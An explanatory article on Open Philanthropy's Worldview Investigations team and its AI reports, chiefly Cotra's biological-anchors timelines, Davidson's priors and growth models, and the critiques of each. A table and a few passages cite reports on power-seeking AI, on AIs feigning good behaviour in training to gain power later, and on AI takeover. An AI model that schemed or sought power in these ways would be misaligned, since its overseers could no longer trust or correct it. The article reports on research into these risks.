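# Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team and its reports on AI

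## The team, its purpose and its way of working

Worldview Investigations was a small research team at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. From 2019 its members wrote long public reports about advanced artificial intelligence. They asked when it might arrive and how quickly it might change the economy, and they tried to estimate the probability that it ends in catastrophe. Many later arguments about AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some stated level, usually given as probabilities by year) start from these reports or from criticisms of them.

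Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but its money still came mostly from Good Ventures. For most of its history it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By the time it changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, it was working with many more donors.

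### Why a grantmaker wanted such a team

In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended well over $100 million in grants for causes as different as cage-free eggs, criminal justice reform and the risks of advanced AI. How to divide money among them depends on one's worldview, and no experiment will settle the question. In 2016 Open Philanthropy described a worldview as "a set of highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour one kind of giving over another.

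One such belief concerned transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it for many years, had argued in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was above 10%. The organisation funded work on AI risk partly for that reason, so if he was badly wrong, it was misdirecting a good deal of money.

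Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, therefore announced a new "worldview investigations" function, with the 2036 claim as his example of what it should examine. Staff would identify the debatable views that drove the choice of causes, study the arguments on both sides, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. He said he would consider it a major benefit if the work changed the views of either Open Philanthropy or its critics. Nick Beckstead led the effort at first. The goal for the first year was to produce fairly thorough write-ups on one or two key beliefs, not necessarily fit to publish.

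A year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky called the team's work crucial to deciding how to divide spending between "long-termist" giving, which aims to improve civilisation's long-term prospects, and helping people and animals sooner. He still thought it reasonably likely that more than half of all available capital would go to long-termist giving.

The team also wanted a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers to be able to follow the organisation's views on AI, and then either come to agree or show where those views were wrong. Joe Carlsmith, who joined full-time at the start of 2019 and eventually led the team, recalled this aim from an early meeting about the team's mandate in his farewell post of 3 November 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. The model was GiveWell's published analysis of charities that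 hand out anti-malarial bednets, which a committed reader can work through and anyone else can spot-check. Carlsmith and his colleagues knew that most of their audience would do neither, but they were betting that making it possible was healthy, for themselves as well as for others.

GiveWell's analysts can start from trials when they assess bednets, but there are no trials of transformative AI. A sceptical reader of the team's reports can check the reasoning and the inputs, but has no comparable body of outcomes to test the conclusions against.

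### From many questions to one

Karnofsky had expected the work to be hard, but it went even more slowly than he had expected. In the review for 2019, he attributed this to the team's choice of questions, each of which spanned several academic fields without fitting the methods of any. An analyst had to get up to speed on several literatures, knowing they would never be a real expert in one, and had to keep deciding which sub-questions to study properly and which to look at quickly. The closest thing to a finished example was Luke Muehlhauser's report on moral patienthood (which beings' interests count morally), which he wrote before the team existed.

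The team began with several questions about AI risk. Once its members saw how long each would take, they kept only the question of whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. By the time of that review, they had three late-stage drafts and one new colleague, Tom Davidson. Karnofsky still called the work "a very hard area to hire for".

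The choice makes sense, since a danger a century away would justify much less spending. But it meant that the team's first long study of how AI might cause a catastrophe did not appear until 2021, although Open Philanthropy had begun making grants on AI risk around 2015 and 2016.

The timelines reports came out first. Karnofsky listed three in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*: Carlsmith's report on the computing power of the human brain, Ajeya Cotra's draft on AI timelines, and Davidson's estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can), based on the record of other research efforts. He then gave the team two new jobs. One was to assess what risks transformative AI might pose. The other, unrelated to AI, was to update the values that Open Philanthropy used in its nearer-term giving, such as how many dollars a year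 of healthy life is worth.

*Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, reported Davidson's study of whether AI could speed up economic growth and Carlsmith's draft on existential risk from power-seeking AI, meaning AI systems that gain or keep influence in ways their makers did not intend. Berger, by then co-chief executive, had himself written up the health values in 2021 with a colleague, Peter Favaloro. After that, nearly all the team's published work was about AI.

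Carlsmith remembers an early summary of the team's investigations: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." It is still the easiest way to sort the reports. "Soon" refers to timelines, "fast" to how quickly AI goes from useful to overwhelming, "big" to economic growth, and "bad" to catastrophe.

### Who did the work

Three people wrote most of the reports. Cotra, who trained in electrical engineering and computer science, joined the organisation in 2016 and worked on AI from 2018. Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy. Davidson studied physics and philosophy and had been a data scientist at a startup. Their reports draw heavily on economics and neuroscience, but none of them came from either academic field, which is one reason outside reviewers were so important.

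Lukas Finnveden also belongs on the list, though he wrote none of the famous forecasts. Carlsmith credits him with work on how AI could help a small group seize power (written with Davidson and Rose Hadshar), on making deals with misaligned AI systems, and on how honestly people should deal with AIs. David Roodman, who wrote a report on the long-run path of world output, was never officially on the team. Carlsmith includes his report with the team's because it came from "a similar impulse within the organization".

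Karnofsky was the team's most important reader. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra said that Karnofsky, who was her manager, wanted to know how long the timelines were, how fast the takeoff would be and exactly how an AI could take over. He liked to have replies ready for the ten best counterarguments, and replies to the replies. But he behaved "more like a research PI", the principal investigator of a university laboratory. Cotra's project was her own rather than part of a larger study of his, and he argued over it with her at length.

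That helps explain why nobody on the team ever published a joint model and answer, even though the reports cover parts of the same question and draw on one another. Karnofsky came closest to a synthesis in *Most Important Century* (2021), a series of posts on his own blog that drew on much of the research.

Cotra also thought it was something of an accident that Open Philanthropy did this work itself. Under different leadership, she said, it would probably have paid an outside institute to do it. She worked there for more than six years before she made her first grant.

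### How a report came about

A report usually had one named author, who might spend more than a year on it. The author read across the relevant fields, built a model or an argument, and sent drafts to specialists. Cotra's and Carlsmith's best-known reports first appeared publicly as drafts. Cotra posted hers on LessWrong, an internet forum, where strangers criticized it.

Davidson's growth report includes some of the criticism it received, in an appendix that links to reviews by economists, including his exchanges with the sceptical ones. The report also opens with advice on which parts to read, depending on how technical the reader is. None of the reports came much closer than this to the spot-checking that Carlsmith describes.

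The reports also gave probabilities. Carlsmith or Cotra would write down a percentage and the intermediate guesses behind it, where a think tank might write "a serious possibility". Most of those percentages are judgements, not measured frequencies, and both writers were open about that. The numbers make the reasoning easier to challenge, because a critic who thinks one input is ten times too high can change it and see how the answer changes.

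The team continued to publish a lot while the rest of Open Philanthropy was publishing less. The organisation had once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and had planned to explain the grants it turned down. Cotra said that the organisation gave up much of this, first because it was impractical and later because opponents were looking for material to embarrass it with.

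The reports never became Open Philanthropy's official position. In a list of its staff's writings on AI, Open Philanthropy warned that these did not represent its "institutional view", and added, "No such view exists." Its staff and grantees disagreed too much to have one. The warning is fair to the authors, who were speaking for themselves, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2019 plan to document the views that "we" hold and that guide grants. A reader who refuted one of the reports would have shown that its author was wrong, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether any grant would have changed.

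### The terms and the reports

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Carlsmith compared computers with brains in FLOP per second, a measure of speed. These quantities are so large that the authors mostly think in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less computation. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. Suppose developers now train a model with ten times as many FLOP as in the base year, using methods that need a third as much computation for the same ability. Effective compute has risen thirtyfold, and a forecaster who tracked only hardware would miss much of that increase.

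The table lists the main reports and the answers people usually cite from them. Each answer comes with conditions that are too long to fit in the table.

| Report | Author | Date | Question | Headline answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* | Carlsmith | 2020 | How fast must a computer be to do what a brain does? | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software |
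| *Modeling the Human Trajectory* | Roodman | 2020 | What does the long history of world output imply about future growth? | Taken literally, the trend runs to infinity around 2047 |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (draft) | Cotra | 2020 | When will someone be able to afford to train transformative AI? | Even odds by about 2050 |
| *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* | Davidson | 2021 | How likely is artificial general intelligence, going only by the record of comparable research? | About 8% by 2036 |
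| *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* | Davidson | 2021 | Could growth become many times faster this century? | Plausible, if AI can replace people in most jobs |
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (draft) | Carlsmith | 2021 | How likely is a catastrophe of this kind by 2070? | About 5%, which he later raised to more than 10% |
| *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover* | Cotra | 2022 | What happens if companies race ahead with the most straightforward training methods? | Takeover is more likely than not |
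| *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* | Davidson | 2023 | How long from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them? | About three years, as a median |
| *Scheming AIs* | Carlsmith | 2023 | Will AIs feign good behaviour in training in order to gain power later? | About 25% |

### Where the members went

The team shrank over about three years. Cotra was the first to leave, though she stayed at Open Philanthropy. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, its charitable foundation left hundreds of people without grants they had been promised. Open Philanthropy issued an emergency call for applications, and Cotra made around 50 grants in about six weeks. She stayed in grantmaking and took charge of the technical AI safety programme the following year.

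The team then lost Karnofsky, its chief reader. He helped run the organisation until July 2023 and left for a think tank in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky Is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. The AI teams no longer reported to him by October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session with staff. A separate team for setting priorities among catastrophic risks had started work a couple of months earlier. Cotra said that after Karnofsky's departure the leadership's demand for the old kind of deep research "evaporated a little bit". Davidson and Carlsmith still published two of the longest reports that year.

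Davidson left in early 2025 for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* lists him as a senior research fellow, with articles as recent as October 2026. Finnveden moved that summer to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, where he lists his job as research analyst. Carlsmith left on 31 October 2025 and went to the AI company Anthropic. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he works there on the constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the company's AI should think and behave. Cotra spent her last year advising on strategy, then joined METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. She works there on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*.

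There seems to be no public record of whether or when Open Philanthropy formally closed the team. In July 2025, Joe Carlsmith's staff page on the Open Philanthropy site still listed him as a senior research analyst in "Global Catastrophic Risks Worldview Investigations". By the time the organisation changed its name that November, all four researchers named here had left or moved to other work.

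## Cotra's forecast from computing power, and how it has fared

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford that much. Her estimate was for a single enormous training run. That is close to the most brute-force route possible, so a cleverer one might produce transformative AI sooner.

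### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's forecast starts from Carlsmith's 2020 report, which put the brain somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a blog post explaining Cotra's work, summarizes the reasoning. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each fires about once a second, and one firing is worth about one FLOP, which gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Most experts' estimates also fell within Carlsmith's range, though it covers a factor of 10,000.

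Cotra took 10¹⁵ as her central figure and added one order of magnitude, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Her transformative model would therefore perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it needs to process what a person takes in during one second. Neural networks of the time had a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. She used that ratio to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.

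Training such a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra's formula is:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well. The part in brackets is the number of these experiences it needs, which grows with the number of parameters, P. Cotra estimated α at about 0.8 from earlier machine-learning results and set K at 1,700 in a worked example. If the horizon is a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ experiences, and the whole run takes roughly 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Her full calculation uses a probability distribution for each quantity and has a median of about 10³⁸ FLOP.

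If the model could learn from feedback that arrives within half a minute, the same run would need about a millionth of the computing power. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from the fact that machines need far more practice than people to learn a skill. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, practised for 400,000 subjective years, while a human professional needs a few. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a learning method by hand. Training would have to discover it, as evolution did for humans, and evolution received feedback only about once per generation.

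On the other hand, a person can approve or reject an action long before its consequences are known. Developers might also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. And the long-range part of a task can be simple. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game lasts about 20 minutes. Cotra left the question open and divided the possibilities into three. Together with three rougher comparisons from biology, these gave her six anchors.

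| Anchor | What training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | About 1,000 times what a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A long horizon, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
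| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor begins with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because human artefacts take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, so she reasoned that if transformative AI needed only a little more computation, some company would surely have built it already. She therefore ruled out amounts below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

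For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ FLOP per second. The rate treats our average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumes 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment. The genome anchor is based on the 750 million bytes of human DNA. Cotra was sceptical of it because, if it were right, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person should have cost only a few million dollars to train, and nobody had such a model.

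The weights are her own judgement, and she warned that other people's intuitions would differ. For the last 10%, she assumed no transformative AI this century.

### From a training run to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The medium-horizon run would have cost 300 quadrillion dollars, far more money than exists. The date therefore depends on how quickly three things change, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, set out in a 2022 summary of the report:

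- **Spending.** The largest training run costs $1 billion by 2025. The sum then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- **Hardware.** The price of computation halves every 2.5 years or so, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- **Algorithms.** The computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years.

Together, these gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were too high by early dates, since regulation or some other obstacle could get in the way, and too low by later ones, since researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

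In his 2022 post, Alexander tested how far he could move the forecast by changing the weights, cutting the spending ceiling to a tenth, and assuming slower economic growth, slower hardware progress and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only to about 2065. He found this more worrying than reassuring, because the anchors cover a huge range and several of the inputs are close to guesses, yet four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, close to most other people's forecasts.

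Cotra revised her forecast before critics had finished responding to it. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her model's output had been close to her overall view in 2020. Her new median for transformative AI was about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and had come to think that short-horizon training might accomplish a lot. She attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation, and less to events.

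Her later comments appear to imply roughly even odds by 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone than transformative AI.

### Whether biology can tell anyone the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole approach in a long 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a brain and an AI use computation differently, so knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. People had been producing estimates like this for decades, and Alexander paraphrased him as saying that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another one showing that AI is 30 years away. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a new method well before 2050, and had offered even odds on 2030 in a half-serious bet.

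Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. He said she had never claimed that transformative AI would come from one giant training run, or that her compute estimates settled the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses but still found the method useful. He argued that if brute force becomes affordable around some date, that date is a soft upper limit, and a new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected would only make transformative AI arrive sooner.

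This is a good defence of the method, but a weaker defence of "2050". Cotra's overall median in 2020 was also about 2050, so readers who took the number at face value read her correctly.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that the anchors add little to the assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computation, will continue. If it does, he argued, there will eventually be enough computing power for anything, even a rerun of animal evolution. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that transformative AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends. The most useful observation by any early critic turned out to be nostalgebraist's brief remark that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image recognition.

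### The growth rate

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet judge Cotra's predicted date, but the inputs to her forecast can already be checked. In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's later model, which derives from Cotra's, with Epoch's data. Alexander used this comparison in his February 2026 review and applied most of the result to Cotra's model as well.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch's figure |
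|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 1.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithms | about 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | about 2.4x | 10.7x |

The forecast column follows from Cotra's assumptions for annual growth after 2025: 1.4x for spending, 1.3x for hardware and 1.3x for algorithms. Alexander writes at one point that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6x a year. That seems to be a slip, since 3.6x is Epoch's figure for physical computation alone. The actual gap is wider than he says.

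GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor puts the requirement at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude more. Closing that gap would take about 31 years at the forecast growth rate, until 2051, or about 11 years at 10.7x a year, until 2031.

The choice of anchor also matters much less at the faster rate. The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 19 years to close at the forecast rate and about seven years at Epoch's. Cotra put a great deal of work into choosing between anchors, but acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

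Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two or three years, because it is easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as vague as transformative AI. Her adjustment went the wrong way, but it was not the main problem. At the paper's rate, the journey in the example still takes about 23 years, which is far too long. Alexander explains that recognising images at AlexNet's level was an old, simple task on which researchers had already made the easy gains, while methods at the frontier were improving much faster.

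Correcting only the figure for algorithms shortens the example to about 16 years, or 2036. Algorithms therefore account for most of the error, and faster growth in physical computation for the rest. The table's comparison of physical computation is a little unfair to Cotra. She expected spending to rise rapidly from about $1 million for AlphaStar to $1 billion by 2025, and only then to slow to growth of 1.4x a year, whereas Epoch's data come largely from the years of that rapid rise.

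Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, which makes the revision sound simpler than it was. Faster growth alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from a much lower estimate of how much computation full automation needs, inferred from how much AI research 2024 systems could already do.

People whose predictions pointed to a later date than Cotra's have fared worse. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put superforecasters' predictions from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model, which moved the median to about 2090. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, and thought the record at the end of 2024 would be $35 million. Epoch estimates that someone had already spent more than that by 2023. Algorithms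 were the only input on which the superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra did.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a better forecast. He reran the model in 2022 with faster algorithmic progress, and by the time he updated *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, his median for artificial general intelligence was 2030 or earlier. He also identified why Cotra's range was too narrow. She had given each growth rate a single value instead of a distribution, so her model could not account for the possibility that one of them was badly wrong. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' medians today.

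### How much credit the method deserves

Alexander judges the forecast generously. He says Cotra bet correctly that progress would be smooth and would come mostly from computation, at a time when many people thought this was silly. In his view, changing one or two numbers in her model gives a forecast that would have looked remarkable in 2020. The odder anchors don't worry him, because the high and low ones roughly cancel, and keeping only the medium horizon hardly moves the median.

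Some of Alexander's readers disagreed. They argued that averaging helps when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the estimates have no connection with it. To them, a calculation made up almost entirely of nematodes was a sign that something had gone wrong earlier in the reasoning. They also thought Alexander had overlooked Yudkowsky's new method. Since 2024, developers have considerably improved their models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which doesn't increase the size of the training run. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times more than the last. Alexander considers this only a kink in the trend. Either way, a forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed this source of improvement.

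Others suspected that Cotra had settled on 2050 first and chosen her inputs to fit. They said that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted another input until the answer sounded respectable again. Alexander replied that she had almost no other study to draw on, and that the rest of her inputs were roughly correct. Nobody can really test the suspicion, but a simpler explanation fits most of the facts, which is that she relied on a weak source for a question she had spent little time on.

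David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422*, found a more awkward problem. To judge how far machine learning lagged behind the brain, Cotra had compared engineers' work with nature's in general, including dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons suggested a gap of about 2.5 orders of magnitude, though she settled on one order of magnitude. But they didn't depend on the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have given much the same gap in 2000, when the algorithms were far worse, or in 2040. Alexander wondered whether everybody had missed this. The problem doesn't affect the growth rates, but it leaves the starting point of the neural-network anchors with less support than the length of the report suggests.

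### What forecasters kept

Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found Cotra's forecast the most informative, and for several years other people tended to start their own timelines by amending hers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, made the most consequential amendment. He changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. He then became the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

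Critics dispute how much that scenario owes to Cotra. Kokotajlo had kept her framework but replaced her biologically based estimate of the computation required with his own. One critic thought it strange to call this building on her work. Another asked what use a model is if it gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in. Kokotajlo answered that he had not started from the date, and that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, which seems to be what the spreadsheet was good for.

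His group, the AI Futures Project, has since replaced the brain with METR's time horizons as the basis for estimating the effective compute needed for an AI that can take over coding. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour, on mostly software tasks. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

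Alexander credits Cotra with introducing the idea, but her horizon length is a different quantity. It is how long a model must wait for feedback in training, while METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do. He conflates the two when he says that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because models have already mastered tasks that take people seconds. A model trained on feedback that arrives within seconds could still do a day's work. Cotra listed that as a reason the short horizon might be enough, and the progress METR has recorded is, if anything, slight evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

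The AI Futures team has guessed that AI would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself. If that means 120 to 500 working hours, METR's trend would reach it between mid-2027 and early 2028. Alexander cautions that the required horizon could be quite different on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

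## Davidson's forecasts from economic history and growth models

Cotra's forecast relied on a theory of what it takes to train a brain-sized model. Davidson wanted to see how much he could say without one, first using almost no information about AI and then using the history of the world economy. Two years later he returned to Cotra's framework and added AI's own contribution to AI research, which she had left out.

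### Sixty-four years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) yet. Davidson counts a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a person doing the same work. He asked what the isolated person should believe by 2021 about when AGI will arrive.

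The French mathematician Laplace had answered a similar question about how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value of that chance was equally likely. If each year of AI research is a trial, and there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, his rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

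Davidson thought this much too high. The same rule gives the field a 50% chance of succeeding in its first year and 91% within ten, and ambitious research almost never goes like that. So he made the chance of success on the first trial an input. If p is that chance and n is the number of failures so far, then in his preferred version:

Chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (1/p + n)

With p = 1/300, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379. The chance of success by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

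The 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, a drop of less than a fifth, so the answer depends mostly on p. Choosing 1/300 is equivalent to saying in 1956 that the field had an even chance of succeeding within about 300 years. Davidson chose this value by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 of these, with a median time to completion of 75 years, but the list leaves out projects that failed. He called all of his comparisons weak and favoured values of p from 1/1000 to 1/100.

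Instead of a year, a trial can be a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, or in the computation used for the largest AI systems. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many trials, which raises the forecast considerably.

| What counts as a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
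| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts the count at roughly when computing power equal to a brain's became affordable. For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and put the last 10% on AGI being impossible. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18% by 2036, a range that includes the 10% Karnofsky had asked the team to examine.

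Some readers still preferred Laplace's rule. In the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a summary he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson gave them a counterexample in which too much optimism at the start leads to too much pessimism later. If you had thought in 1956 that there was a 20% chance AGI was impossible, and otherwise followed Laplace's rule, the failures up to 2020 would have almost convinced you that it was impossible. You would then give AGI less than a 2% chance of arriving by 2036. If you had started from 1% a year instead, you would give it 6.3%.

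The method's obvious weakness is that it ignores what AI can actually do. In 2021 Davidson listed this as a reason to think its near-term figures were too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Public models can now finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so the same omission now makes the figures too low. Someone relying on the method alone would have grown slightly more sceptical every year since 2021. The 8% was a sensible starting point for someone who knew nothing else, but it is hard to see why anyone who knows about recent AI progress should stay close to it.

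### Why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up

Davidson's growth report began as an examination of a colleague's strange result. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, compiled estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, when perhaps four million people each lived on the equivalent of $400 a year. Output doubled faster as the economy grew, whereas exponential growth has a fixed doubling time.

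If that continues, output becomes infinite on a particular date. Historically, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time output has doubled. If the next doubling takes 20 years and growth is 40% faster during each one after it, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 years. Roodman's best-fitting curve reaches infinity sooner, in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He added random shocks to the model, hoping to make the explosion avoidable, but found that the chance of avoiding it was one in 10⁶⁹.

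He didn't take this literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a similar curve to world population and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman also checked how well his model would have predicted each period from the data before it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and since 1990 it has been unusually low relative to them. A smooth curve therefore misses both the industrial revolution and the recent slowdown. The median date was still 2047 when Roodman returned to the problem in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026). He takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, which is a more modest and believable claim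 than the date.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, found a feedback loop between ideas and population the most useful explanation for why growth accelerated for thousands of years and then stopped accelerating. A better way of farming, for example, produces extra food, which supports more people, who have more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 in the richer countries, because families began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. After that, new ideas raised incomes instead of population.

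AI could restore the feedback loop. If AI systems can do the work of people, including research, then more output can pay for more computers to run additional AI systems. Those systems would produce more ideas, which would in turn lead to more AI systems.

The algebra shows why so much depends on whether output can buy labour. In the full report, published by Davidson's employer Open Philanthropy, a simplified version of Roodman's theory has this form:

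Output = A × Kᵅ × Lᵝ × W¹⁻ᵅ⁻ᵝ

A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and W is land, which is fixed. Doubling capital, labour and land would double output even with the same technology, because any number of factories can use the same idea. If technology improves too, output more than doubles.

New technology in each year is proportional to Aᵠ × Output, where A is the level of technology and φ measures how past discoveries affect the next one. A negative φ means ideas are getting harder to find. Growth accelerates if the exponents of the inputs that output can buy add up to more than −φ/(1 − φ). Davidson's most cautious value for φ, based on data from economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, was −3, which makes this threshold 0.75.

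Before 1880, higher output could increase both capital and labour, whose exponents add up to about 0.9, and growth accelerated. After 1880, it could increase only capital, whose exponent is about 0.4, and growth held steady. If AI can replace labour, the total returns to about 0.9. The same value of φ, which describes how research difficulty changes as technology advances, works in all three cases, so the theory can explain the end of the acceleration without assuming that research suddenly became harder.

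The best historical evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were cut off from one another for about 10,000 years. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations at the start of that period. With only five regions, that would happen by chance one time in 120. Most papers on long-run growth, however, describe a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution, and the data from before 1500 are too poor to settle which account is right.

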